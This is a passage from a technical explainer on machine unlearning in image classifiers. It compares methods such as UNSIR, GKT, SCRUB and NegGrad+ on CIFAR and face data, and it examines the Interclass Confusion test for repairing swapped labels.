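Here *L* is the classification loss for the class *y* that the model should forget, and *f* is the trained network. The minus sign makes the optimization raise the loss, which produces an input that the network scores as very unlike the class. The second term, with λ set to 0.1, keeps the pixel values small. Without it, according to Tarun and colleagues, the network would start to associate large pixel values with the class.

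The next stage, called impair, trains the network for one epoch on a mixture of this noise, labelled *y*, and real images from the other classes. This is ordinary training that lowers the loss. The error maximisation applies only to the noise pixels, so the weights never go through gradient ascent.

A one-layer model shows why training on such noise can erase a class. Suppose the class's score is the dot product of a weight vector *w* with the image. Among noise images of a given size, the one with the lowest score points in the opposite direction to *w*. Training the model to label that noise *y* adds a multiple of it to *w*, which makes *w* shorter. The score of every real image that matched *w* then moves towards zero. This is not guaranteed in a deep network, but Tarun and colleagues similarly describe the noise as "anti-samples" that overwrite what the network had learned.

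The impair stage also damages the other classes, since it uses a high learning rate. A final repair stage then trains for one more epoch on only the real images. In a face-recognition test with 100 people, the impair stage cut accuracy on the forgotten person from 94 to 2 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on everyone else from 80.63 to 53 per cent. Repair raised accuracy on the others to 72.79 per cent and on the forgotten person to 3 per cent. After a second round of both stages, accuracy was zero on the forgotten person and 70.86 per cent on the others.

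UNSIR needs no images of the forgotten class and only some of the others. Tarun and colleagues used 1,000 images from each of the nine remaining classes on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the data, and 50 per class on CIFAR-100. The whole procedure took less than 4 seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 617 seconds for retraining.

These are their results for removing one CIFAR-10 class:

| Method | ResNet-18: other classes | ResNet-18: removed class | All-CNN: other classes | All-CNN: removed class |
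|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.86% | 81.01% | 82.64% | 91.02% |
| Retraining | 78.32% | 0% | 85.90% | 0% |
| Further training on the retain set | 78.11% | 24.55% | 85.01% | 31.07% |
| NegGrad | 66.67% | 7.44% | 42.39% | 13.47% |
| UNSIR | 71.06% | 0% | 73.90% | 0% |

UNSIR beat NegGrad on both counts, but it lowered accuracy on the classes meant to be kept by 7 to 9 points. The loss was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the accuracy of a ResNet-18 pretrained on a larger image collection fell from 78.68 to 75.36 per cent. UNSIR was less thorough when it removed many people from a face-recognition model. After it removed 20 people from a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the model still recognised 26 per cent of their photos.

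UNSIR can remove a class but not correct it. Its noise depends only on the class label, so it cannot target just the mislabeled images, and Tarun and colleagues say that unlearning part of a class is beyond the scope of their method. If swapped labels make a classifier mistake cats for dogs, UNSIR could end the confusion by making the classifier stop predicting "dog", but every real dog would then get a wrong label. In Tarun and colleagues' experiments, the predictions for images of the removed class were scattered across the remaining classes, which is harmless if the class is meant to disappear but does not repair a class that should be kept.

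### Removing a class without any training data

In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) then asked whether a model could forget a class when no training images are available. Their baseline extends UNSIR by learning a second kind of noise, which minimises the loss for each remaining class and replaces the real images. On CIFAR-10 with All-CNN, accuracy on the nine remaining classes fell from 84.05 to 20.48 per cent, so noise that a network classifies confidently is evidently a poor substitute for photos.

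Their main method, gated knowledge transfer (GKT), trains a new network instead of raising the original model's error. The new network, the student, learns to copy the original one, the teacher, on everything except the forgotten class. A third network generates artificial images on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ as much as possible, and the student learns to match the teacher on them. A filter discards any image for which the teacher's probability of the forgotten class is 0.01 or more. The student starts from random weights, so it should learn the class only if information about it gets past the filter.

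With All-CNN on CIFAR-10, the student reached 81.97 per cent accuracy on the remaining classes and 0 per cent on the forgotten one. Other networks did much worse. A ResNet9's accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 84.83 to 56.83 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 82.76 to 39.44 per cent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

The method is also sensitive to when training stops. As the student learns the remaining classes, it differs from the teacher mostly on the forgotten class, so the generator produces more and more images related to that class. In one experiment, accuracy on the forgotten class rose sharply after about 250 epochs. Chundawat and colleagues report the best version of the student that still had 0 per cent accuracy on the forgotten class. Finding that version requires real images to test on, which a company that has lost its data would not have.

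*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) substitutes adversarial samples for the missing data and restricts the directions in which the weights can move, to avoid reducing performance on the other classes.

UNSIR and GKT both did poorly when Li and colleagues tested them on a ResNet-18 that had reached 93.24 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10. After UNSIR, the network still correctly classified 70.46 per cent of the training images of the class it was supposed to forget. Its overall test accuracy of 89.21 per cent was higher than the retrained network's 84.15 per cent, but only because the test set includes the removed class. GKT brought the accuracy on that class to zero, but its test accuracy across all ten classes was 9.80 per cent, no better than guessing.

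Li and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers, which may explain part of the failure, since Tarun and colleagues had worked with a much less accurate ResNet-18. Better tuning might help both methods, but it requires checking the results on real images, including images of the forgotten class, and both methods were designed to work without such images.

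## SCRUB, which alternates forgetting with relearning

NegGrad+ raises the error on the forget set and protects the retain set in the same update. SCRUB (SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound), which Kurmanji and colleagues proposed alongside it, alternates between one pass through the data to forget and another to repair the damage. It also measures forgetting differently, by how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original model's.

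### The teacher, the student and the objective

SCRUB keeps the original model, with its weights frozen, as a "teacher" and trains a copy of it, the "student". The student should end up matching the teacher on the retain set and differing from it on the forget set.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives class *k* the probability *p*ₖ and the student gives it *q*ₖ, the divergence for that image is

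*d* = Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. For the cat photo labelled "dog", the original network gave probabilities of 0.118 for cat, 0.876 for dog and 0.006 for car. If the student has moved to 0.536, 0.455 and 0.010, the divergence is 0.39. If the student is almost certain of "cat" and gives "dog" only 0.009, the divergence is about 3.7.

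Training the student to maximise the divergence on the forget set alone also made it worse on the retain set, so Kurmanji and colleagues added two terms. The full objective, which the student should minimise, is

*L* = α × (mean divergence on the retain set) + γ × (mean cross-entropy loss on the retain set) − (mean divergence on the forget set)

The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on retained images, and the second, a cross-entropy term, trains it on their labels. The third term is subtracted, so training pushes the student away from the teacher on the forget set. Leaving out the cross-entropy term made a small but consistent difference to results on the retained images, and the forget error was sometimes higher without it.

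### The algorithm

Minimising all three terms at once made the loss oscillate, because an update that helps one goal can undo progress on the other. SCRUB therefore alternates between them:

1. Copy the original model's weights into the student.
2. Go through the forget set once, in batches. After each batch, change the weights in the direction that increases the divergence from the teacher.
3. Go through the retain set once, changing the weights to reduce the first two terms of the objective.
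4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. Run any remaining epochs on the retain set only.

The balance between forgetting and retaining depends on the number of epochs of each kind and on the batch sizes, since smaller batches mean more updates per epoch. The constants α and γ apply only in step 3, so they don't set this balance the way β does in NegGrad+. These are some of the settings for ResNet. The update counts follow from the set sizes.

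| Forget set | Batch size, forget / retain | Forgetting epochs | Restoring epochs | Forgetting updates | Restoring updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class, about 4,000 images | 512 / 128 | 2 | 3 | about 16 | about 850 |
| 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class | 16 / 64 | 5 | 5 | 35 | about 3,100 |
| 25 images of one CIFAR-5 class | 32 / 32 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 150 |

Very few of SCRUB's updates are for forgetting. To remove a whole class, it takes about 16 steps away from the teacher, and the remaining steps train on retained images. The learning rate starts at 0.0005 and later drops to a tenth of that. Kurmanji and colleagues call this drop crucial for controlling the oscillation.

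Training stops when the forget error has risen without the retain error getting worse. No formula determines this point, so the person tuning the method has to find numbers of epochs that reach it.

Kurmanji and colleagues tested the schedule by removing parts of it, using both ResNet and All-CNN on their two small data sets:

- With forgetting epochs only, the forget error rose, but so did the errors on the retain set and on validation images.
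- With too few forgetting epochs, the forget error rose at first and then fell again as the restoring epochs brought the old predictions back.
- Without the final run of restoring epochs, the student never reached a good balance, even with more rounds of alternation.

The third result seems inconsistent with the published settings. Six of the twelve experiments, including those in the second and third rows above, used equal numbers of the two kinds of epoch. If those numbers are totals, as the pseudocode suggests, these runs had no extra restoring epochs at the end.

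### Why the forgetting step is nearly gradient ascent

The slope of the divergence with respect to the student's score for class *k* is *q*ₖ − *p*ₖ. A forgetting step of size η therefore changes each score as follows:

*z*ₖ ← *z*ₖ + η(*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)

Gradient ascent on a label uses the same formula, except that it replaces *p*ₖ with 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. If the teacher is nearly certain of its prediction, its probabilities are close to 1 and 0, and the two updates are almost the same. For any class, they differ by at most η times the total probability the teacher assigns to the classes it did not predict. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) accordingly describes SCRUB as gradient ascent on the forget set and gradient descent on the retain set.

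However, the label in question is the one the teacher predicts, and the forgetting step never uses the label in the training data. Suppose a photo of a cat is labelled "dog". The table shows one unit step in two cases. In the first, the teacher has memorised the wrong label and gives "dog" a probability of 0.999, and the student starts at 0.30 for cat, 0.69 for dog and 0.01 for car. In the second, the teacher never fitted the wrong label and gives "cat" 0.999, and the student starts at 0.69 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.01 for car.

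| Teacher's prediction | Update | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | SCRUB | +0.299 | −0.309 | +0.010 |
| "Dog" | Ascent on the label "dog" | +0.300 | −0.310 | +0.010 |
| "Cat" | SCRUB | −0.309 | +0.299 | +0.010 |
| "Cat" | Ascent on the label "dog" | +0.690 | −0.700 | +0.010 |

If the teacher has memorised a photo's wrong label, SCRUB pushes the student towards the right answer. But if the teacher already classifies the photo correctly, SCRUB pushes the student away from the right answer and towards the wrong label. Gradient ascent on the loss for the training label would have done no harm in this second case. If the student then predicts the wrong label, "dog", the forget error falls, because that prediction counts as a failure to forget.

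How much this matters depends on how closely the original model fitted its training data. In the experiments with swapped labels, the original networks fitted every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but missed about 16 per cent of them on Lacuna-10, the celebrity photos. SCRUB still ended with a forget error above 97 per cent on Lacuna-10, so the other images evidently outweighed the harmful updates. A network trained with stronger safeguards against memorisation could leave many more wrong labels unfitted. A simple precaution is to skip the forgetting step for any mislabelled image that the original model already classifies differently from its label.

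At the start, the student is identical to the teacher, so *q*ₖ − *p*ₖ is zero for every class and the forgetting step has no effect. Something else must first make the two networks differ, probably weight decay or batch normalisation. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each update, and batch normalisation rescales a network's features differently during training. The forgetting steps then enlarge that difference, even when it is in the wrong direction. If the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.876 and the student has drifted up to 0.95, the next step raises the dog score further. The problem is negligible when the teacher is confident, because with a teacher at 0.999, a unit step can raise the score by no more than 0.001.

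### Rewinding to a lower error

A very high forget error is a drawback for privacy, so Kurmanji and colleagues added a variant called SCRUB+R, for "rewind". It saves a copy of the student after every epoch. It then measures the final student's error on validation images with the same mix of classes as the forget set, and goes back to the saved copy whose forget error is closest to that error.

The reasoning is that the final student has forgotten as much as it can, so whatever it gets right on the validation images must come from the retain set. In one test, the forget set was 100 correctly labelled images of one CIFAR-10 class and the network was a ResNet:

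| Model | Forget error | Accuracy of a membership inference attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 65.3% |
| Retraining | 29.3% | 54.0% |
| SCRUB | 71.7% | 78.0% |
| SCRUB+R | 19.3% | 58.7% |

The attack tries to tell forgotten images from unseen ones, and random guessing would be right half the time. Without rewinding, SCRUB made the forgotten images easier to pick out than they had been before any unlearning. Rewinding fixed most of that, but the forget error varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Rewinding also can't help if the forget error is still too low when training ends, because there is no better copy to go back to.

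### The "removing biases" experiments

For their "removing biases" experiments, Kurmanji and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and All-CNN on a larger related dataset, then on CIFAR-10 or Lacuna-10. They ran each experiment three times. The forget set was either 100 training images from one class or the whole class.

These are the results for 100 images:

| Data and network | Forget error: retraining | SCRUB | NegGrad+ | Test error: retraining | SCRUB | NegGrad+ |
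|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 29.7% | 70.3% | 53.7% | 17.4% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 25.7% | 29.3% | 45.3% | 16.5% | 16.6% | 21.4% |
| Lacuna-10, ResNet | 1.0% | 4.7% | 13.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Lacuna-10, All-CNN | 0.7% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Kurmanji and colleagues call SCRUB the only consistent top performer at forgetting while preserving the model's usefulness. The results support the claim about usefulness well, since SCRUB's test error stayed within 0.7 points of retraining in all four cases. But the stated goal for forgetting was the highest forget error, and NegGrad+ achieved that in three of the four. SCRUB's results also varied a great deal. On CIFAR-10, its forget error was 70.3 per cent with one network and 29.3 per cent with the other, although it used the same batch sizes and numbers of epochs for both.

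SCRUB was much more reliable at removing a whole class, with a forget error of 100 per cent on both data sets and both networks. NegGrad+ reached 91.3 and 87.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only 14.9 and 6.6 per cent on Lacuna-10. A whole class is easier to remove partly because the restoring epochs contain no images of it, so nothing in them restores the old predictions.

A larger test used VGG16, a network with about 138 million weights, on CIFAR-100. When the forget set was one class of 400 images, SCRUB again reached a forget error of 100 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for NegGrad+. Its test error was 38.3 per cent, against 36.9 for retraining and 43.2 for NegGrad+. When the forget set was 10 images, the forget error was 45 per cent for SCRUB, 44 per cent for NegGrad+ and 19 per cent for a retrained network. Bad-T had the highest forget error in that test, at 96 per cent, but its test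 error was 47.1 per cent, about 9 points higher than SCRUB's. Bad-T trains the student to copy a deliberately incompetent second teacher on the forget set.

### No bias to remove

The main problem with these experiments is that they involve no known bias. The forget sets hold ordinary photos with correct labels. Nobody added a misleading background, distorted the labels of one group or checked whether the original network treated any group unfairly. The results show how far a method can raise the error on chosen images and how much this worsens performance on others, but not whether it can stop a model from relying on a misleading cue or a protected attribute.

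On photos like these, a high forget error can even mean that unlearning harmed the model. After SCRUB, the ResNet classified about 30 of the 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 70 after retraining. SCRUB therefore introduced about 40 new mistakes, each of which counts as a success in the experiment.

Test error was only 0.6 points higher than after retraining. Even if all the extra mistakes fell on the forgotten photos' class, which makes up a tenth of the test images, the error on that class would have risen by only about 6 points. So the network misclassified most of the 100 forgotten photos but still recognised most new photos of the same class. It had learned to get particular images wrong, which explains why the membership inference attack found them so easily. A user who wants to change how a model treats a whole group of people or objects needs a change that carries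 over to new images.

The criticism applies to only part of Kurmanji and colleagues' evidence. Removing a whole class is a realistic task in itself. Their experiments on class confusion introduce a real fault, and SCRUB repaired it about as well as retraining in several settings.

### Running time

SCRUB was 5.3 to 7.8 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 to 2.8 times as fast on Lacuna-10. It was faster than NegGrad+ in every case but slower than Bad-T, which was 16 to 20 times as fast as retraining.

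Other groups report larger time savings. Li and colleagues found that SCRUB took 3 per cent of the time needed to retrain a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) reports 330 minutes for SCRUB and 4,667 for retraining, about 14 times as long, on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes. The saving depends heavily on the length of the original training, which was 182 epochs for ImageNet-1K. SCRUB always needs several passes through the retain set, so it remains much slower than methods that use only the forget set.

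### Limits, replications and critiques

Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge several limits. SCRUB has no theoretical guarantees, so they warn that it is not proven to remove a harmful behaviour and that users should audit the model afterwards. The alternating objective is hard to tune and can be unstable. Cautious tuning, meant to protect performance on the retained images, can end training before the forget error is high enough. They also trained their networks without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, so the original models memorised more than a modern classifier would. This memorisation makes them confident teachers, which suit SCRUB best.

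SCRUB is still a standard point of comparison, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) lists it among the state-of-the-art methods. Independent tests have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested it on forgetting 1,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class. After SCRUB with its original settings, the network still recognised all of them, compared with 93.4 per cent after retraining. They then chose the 1,000 images with the highest loss, which should be the easiest to forget. The network still recognised 99.2 per cent of these after SCRUB, compared with 67.3 per cent after retraining. However, SCRUB removed a whole class completely, with a test accuracy of 83.6 per cent against 84.2 for retraining, and it was among the best methods for undoing flipped labels.

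The failures on part of a class probably reflect the settings, since the same method raised the forget error far above that of retraining in one of Kurmanji and colleagues' tests. The method is still hard to use, because no fixed settings seem to carry over from one network to another.

Tuning did not solve every problem either. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each method, then removed 100 classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They also tested pseudo-labelling, a simple alternative that relabels each forget image with its most probable remaining class and trains on the new labels.

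| Model | Accuracy on removed classes, test images | Accuracy on other classes, test images | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.5% | – |
| Retraining | 0% | 75.6% | 4,667 |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 65.7% | 330 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 76.9% | 30 |

SCRUB forgot the classes but lost about 10 points on the others. Pseudo-labelling lost nothing on them and took a tenth of the time. When Kim and colleagues chose the 100 classes to resemble those of another data set, SCRUB degraded badly. They suspect the cause is its unbounded objective, a weakness it shares with gradient ascent.

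Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. If a forget set of *n* images is a random sample of the training data, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on test images. They prove that the probability of a gap of ε or more between the two accuracies is at most 2 exp(−2*n*ε²). For 1,000 images, the probability of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3 per cent. Raising the error on such a set far above the test error therefore makes the model less like a retrained one. The argument assumes that the labels in the forget set are at least as accurate as those in the test set, so it does not apply to raising the error on images that someone has identified as mislabelled.

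Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent, with and without descent on the retain set, and found that most runs either changed the model little or broke it. They did not run these tests on SCRUB, but they write that it faces similar underlying challenges. One of these is that a large enough search over settings will turn up some run that appears to succeed. SCRUB's settings did differ between experiments, but Kurmanji and colleagues chose them using the forget, retain and validation errors, which a user can also measure without retraining.

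Another of their results suggests that the final restoring epochs, which can undo much of the damage from forgetting, would not help in some cases. In a small constructed example, four positive training points lie at the same spot, and two of them must be forgotten. Ascent on those two exactly cancels ordinary training on the other two, so the model behaves as if all four had been removed. It settles on a boundary that misclassifies both of the points it was supposed to keep, whereas retraining would get 11 of the 12 retained points right. That boundary is a local minimum, so small training steps on the retained data do not lead out of it, and restoring epochs would leave the model where it is.

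## Repairing confusion between two classes

Unlearning suits swapped labels better than most faults, because all of them are wrong and the model should stop predicting them. The model may still not predict the correct class afterwards. In 2022 Goel and colleagues proposed a test for this kind of repair, and several later papers reuse it.

### The Interclass Confusion test

The test creates the fault deliberately, so the experimenter knows exactly which labels are wrong:

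1. Choose two classes and take *n*/2 training images from each.
2. Swap the labels of these images, so that the chosen cats carry the label "dog" and the chosen dogs the label "cat".
3. Train the original model on the whole training set, including the mislabelled images.
4. Unlearn exactly those *n* images.
5. Count how often the model still confuses the two classes, both on the *n* images and on unseen test images.

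The added confusion comes only from the forget set, so training on the retain set alone could not produce it. A model that still shows this confusion has not unlearned the forget set. Passing the test does not prove that unlearning succeeded, however, because the model could keep other traces of the forgotten images.

Even a retrained network confuses some cats and dogs, because the animals look alike and standard image collections already contain wrong labels. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) found many images that were probably mislabelled or ambiguous in the unaltered versions of CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Goel and colleagues therefore compare each unlearned model with a retrained one, and they say that how to choose a passing score for real data is an open problem.

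The main experiments on CIFAR-10 relabel 2,000 of the 4,000 training cats as dogs and 2,000 of the 4,000 training dogs as cats. Each of these animals is then equally likely to have either label, so the labels contain no information about which are cats and which are dogs.

In a control experiment, Goel and colleagues gave random wrong labels to the same number of images, drawn from all ten classes. The network memorised these labels too, but the test could not reliably detect leftover effects on new images. Random labels probably push similar images towards many different classes, so the effects partly cancel out, while a swap pushes all the affected cats towards "dog".

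### Memorised and generalised confusion

The original network in the CIFAR-10 experiment, a 110-layer ResNet, predicted the wrong label for 3,016 of the 4,000 mislabelled training images (75.4 per cent). It also confused 927 of the 2,000 unseen cats and dogs (46.4 per cent), which is the measure of generalised confusion. The 29-point gap between the two rates comes from memorising particular images.

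After retraining without the mislabelled images, the figures were 9.8 and 9.2 per cent. They are nearly equal because the retrained network had not trained on either group. A repair should lower both figures and close the gap between them. If a method only taught the network to avoid the wrong labels on the 4,000 listed images, the first figure would fall, but the network would still confuse cats and dogs in new images.

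The swap hardly affected the other eight classes. The error on them was 6.9 per cent for the original network and 6.4 per cent after retraining.

Goel and colleagues compared five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, from least to most alike: frog and horse, bird and ship, airplane and deer, automobile and truck, and cat and dog. The more alike the classes were, the more images every model confused, so the researchers conclude that similar pairs are harder to unlearn. But retrained networks also confuse more images when the classes are similar, so part of the increase is unrelated to unlearning.

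Shared features probably explain the rest. A network recognises cats and dogs by similar fur, ears and legs, so updates on one animal also affect the other. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found signs of such sharing when removing whole classes. A CIFAR-10 network that had unlearned automobiles classified many of them as trucks, as a retrained network did. On CIFAR-100, unlearning willow trees lowered accuracy on maple trees, which the network was meant to retain, from 73 to 47 per cent.

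### Changing only the last layers

The early layers of an image network detect general patterns such as edges, and the later ones are more specific to the training data. Early layers also take the most computation to train. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed two simple methods that freeze the early layers and change only the last *k*:

- **EU-k** (exact unlearning) resets the last *k* layers and trains them from scratch on the retain set.
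- **CF-k** (catastrophic forgetting) keeps the existing weights in those layers and continues training them on the retain set. It relies on the tendency of networks to lose what they no longer practise, and it took half as many epochs as EU-k.

They meant these methods partly as a way to check tests of unlearning. Changing one layer should remove less than changing fifty, so a good test should give a worse score to the model with one changed layer.

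Class removal failed this check because, when the forget set was a whole class of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, EU-k with only the last layer reset already scored about the same as full retraining. With the same reset, the Interclass Confusion test still detected both memorised and generalised confusion, and the scores improved gradually as *k* grew. The table shows the share of images each network assigned to the wrong class of the pair. For CIFAR-100, the pair was maple and oak trees, with 400 mislabelled images.

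| Network | Cats and dogs: mislabelled training images | Cats and dogs: test images | Maples and oaks: mislabelled training images | Maples and oaks: test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 46.4% | 98.8% | 35.0% |
| CF-k, last 10 layers | 30.7% | 16.8% | 81.3% | 28.5% |
| CF-k, last 50 layers | 14.2% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| Retraining | 9.8% | 9.2% | 16.0% | 15.5% |

The two tests probably disagree because only the confusion test depends on what the earlier layers have learned. If someone resets the final layer and trains it without any cats, it stops predicting "cat" whatever the earlier layers have learned, because no training example raises the cat score. In the confusion test, both classes stay in the retain set, and the new final layer has to separate them using only the features from the earlier layers. Those layers were trained on labels that gave no signal for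 telling cats from dogs.

### Why a repair has to learn

Goel and colleagues argue that unlearning methods need to be able to learn as well as erase. Suppose a data set has two classes that are easy to separate, and someone swaps the labels of half the images in each. A large network can memorise the labels and get close to 100 per cent on the training set, but it will be right only about half the time on new images. If the mislabelled images are then deleted, the remaining images all have correct labels, so a network retrained on them should do much better than 50 per cent. An unlearning method that matches the retrained network must give the model an ability it never had, which erasing information cannot do. Goel and colleagues therefore expect methods that don't use the retain set to do badly on their test.

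The argument is convincing when half the labels are wrong. If only a tenth are wrong, most cats are still labelled "cat", and the original network has probably already learned the distinction. Removing the memorised exceptions might then be enough to repair the confusion.

A list of wrong labels also gives information about the right ones. With two classes, a network that avoids the wrong label on every listed image must predict the right one, so gradient ascent could in principle teach it to tell the classes apart without any retained images. With ten classes, ruling out "dog" for a photo still leaves nine possible labels.

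*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much unlearning can depend on further training. Its method, RELOAD, takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set and then trains on the retain set. In one experiment, RELOAD was used to remove the digit 8 from a network trained on house numbers. After the ascent step, the network still assigned the highest probability to "8" when shown an image of an 8. After the reset, its predictions collapsed onto a single digit. It could tell the other digits apart again only after the final stage of ordinary training.

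### Two ways to count the errors

Kurmanji and colleagues adapted two measures from Goel and colleagues. Let *A* and *B* be the confused classes, and let *C*(*A*, *B*) be the number of images of class *A* that the model assigns to class *B*. The first measure, interclass confusion error, covers every mistake on the two classes:

IC error = (images of *A* not classified as *A* + images of *B* not classified as *B*) / (all images of *A* and *B*)

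The second covers only the mistakes that mix up the pair:

Fgt error = *C*(*A*, *B*) + *C*(*B*, *A*)

Despite its name, the Fgt error is unrelated to the forget error. It is a raw count of images, although the published tables list it beside percentages. It can therefore exceed 100, and it reaches 108 in one experiment with celebrity photos. Goel and colleagues divide this count by the number of images in the two classes and call the result targeted error.

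Targeted error is easy to lower without repairing the confusion. On a ten-class data set, a model that guesses at random has a targeted error of 10 per cent, close to the 9.2 per cent of the network retrained on correctly labelled cats and dogs. But the random model's overall error on the two classes would be 90 per cent, so a repair has to lower both measures.

### What the methods achieved

Kurmanji and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-5, swapping the labels of half the training images in each of two classes. Their test set has 200 images of these classes. Multiplying the IC error by 200 gives the total number of mistakes, and subtracting the confusion count leaves the images that the model assigned to one of the other three classes. These are the averages for a ResNet over three runs, with the image counts rounded:

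| Model | IC error | All mistakes | Confused with each other | Assigned to another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.0% | 112 | 92 | 20 |
| Retraining | 24.0% | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| SCRUB | 19.0% | 38 | 20 | 18 |
| NegGrad+ | 47.5% | 95 | 69 | 26 |
| Bad-T | 47.3% | 95 | 27 | 68 |
| EU-k | 47.0% | 94 | 63 | 31 |
| CF-k | 54.8% | 110 | 85 | 24 |

Before unlearning, the network got 88 images right and confused 92, roughly what guessing between the two classes would produce. This is expected, because half the labels in each class were wrong.

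SCRUB, which alternates forgetting with relearning, repaired nearly all of this. It left about as much confusion as retraining did and made fewer mistakes overall, but this doesn't show that it beats retraining. The difference is ten images, and SCRUB's IC error had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across the three runs. With All-CNN, retraining did better, at 19.0 per cent compared with 26.0 for SCRUB.

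Bad-T reduced the confusion count from 92 to 27, nearly matching SCRUB on that measure. But the total number of mistakes fell by only 17, because the number of images assigned to a third class rose from 20 to 68. Almost three-quarters of the apparent improvement came from replacing one wrong answer with another. This is consistent with Bad-T's design, since the teacher it copies on the forget set is untrained and provides no information about which class is correct.

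NegGrad+ failed differently. Its forget error averaged 12.67 per cent, with a standard deviation of 21.94. With three runs, these figures are possible only if the error was 38 per cent in one run and zero in the other two, so in two runs the network still predicted the wrong label for every forget image. NegGrad+ may have failed because the setting that Kurmanji and colleagues used for small experiments gives each of the 100 forget images only about a fifth of the weight of a retained image. A higher weight might have worked better, but it could also have made training unstable.

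On the full CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ did raise the forget error, and the result was worse. Here Kurmanji and colleagues mislabelled 2,000 images from each class and tested a ResNet on 2,000 unseen images of the two classes:

| Model | Forget error | All mistakes | Confused with each other | Assigned to another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 625 | 356 | 269 |
| Retraining | 98.6% | 296 | 31 | 264 |
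| SCRUB | 95.5% | 301 | 30 | 271 |
| EU-k | 95.6% | 357 | 53 | 304 |
| NegGrad+ | 80.1% | 822 | 46 | 776 |

After NegGrad+, the network avoided four-fifths of the wrong labels and confused the two classes far less often. But it misclassified 41 per cent of test images from those classes, up from 31 per cent before. A user would have been better off with the original model, even though NegGrad+ would count as a partial success if judged only by the forget error or the confusion count.

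SCRUB was the most consistent of the methods. Kurmanji and colleagues tested two networks on two image collections, each in a small and a large version. In these eight settings, the original models' IC error ranged from 27.7 to 57.5 per cent, and SCRUB's was never more than 7 points above the retrained model's. EU-k did about as well on the larger set of celebrity photos, but on the smaller set it failed in the same way as Bad-T. With All-CNN, it confused the two classes on fewer than 4 of the 200 test images but still misclassified 35 per cent of them.

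### How realistic the test is

The CIFAR-5 results come from 200 test images and three runs, so one image changes the IC error by half a point. The difference between SCRUB and NegGrad+ is large enough to interpret, but the IC errors of NegGrad+, Bad-T and EU-k are within half a point of each other, so their ranking is unreliable.

The choice of classes probably also made the task easier. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the first two classes of CIFAR-10, airplanes and automobiles. These look much less alike than cats and dogs, the pair that Goel and colleagues found hardest.

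Real labelling errors also differ from those in the test. The test picks images at random, so it mislabels many cats that no annotator would mistake for a dog. People are more likely to mislabel ambiguous photos, and a network retrained without those would lose some of its most informative examples near the boundary between the classes. It is also unusual for half the labels in a class to be wrong.

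Finally, the forget set contains every mislabelled image and nothing else. Someone who can list the mislabelled images for two swapped classes also knows their correct labels, and could swap them back and continue training. An audit of real data would usually miss some wrong labels.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Schoepf and colleagues reused the test in 2025 with 1,000 mislabelled images. They place swapped classes between random mislabelling, where the bad examples have nothing in common, and data poisoning, where an attacker adds the same visual mark to every bad example. Potion, one of the methods that look for the fault in a few weights, worked well against the attacker's mark but did severe damage on the other two tasks. Schoepf and colleagues explain that a shared mark probably depends on a small group of weights, while less regular errors are spread across the network. Their overall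 scores average all three tasks, so they do not show which method is best for swapped classes.

*Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) reports a closely related experiment with a ResNet-18. The experiment used CIFAR-10 with labels flipped between similar-looking classes at a rate of 40 per cent. It also used Food-101N, a collection of about 310,000 food photos in which an estimated 20 per cent of the labels are wrong through ordinary error. The table shows test accuracy across all classes. The MUNBa method seeks updates that balance forgetting against retention.

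| Method | CIFAR-10 with flipped labels | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.36% | 71.30% |
| Retraining | 93.27% | 74.19% |
| Gradient ascent alone | 89.53% | 71.19% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 92.79% | 72.84% |
| Random labelling | 92.39% | 73.10% |
| SalUn | 92.58% | 72.86% |
| MUNBa | 92.19% | 72.75% |

Gradient ascent on the forget set changed almost nothing, while every method that also trained on retained images recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the argument that repair requires learning. However, the ascent runs on CIFAR-10 used a learning rate 130 times lower than the other methods to prevent divergence, so the comparison is not a clean test of that argument.

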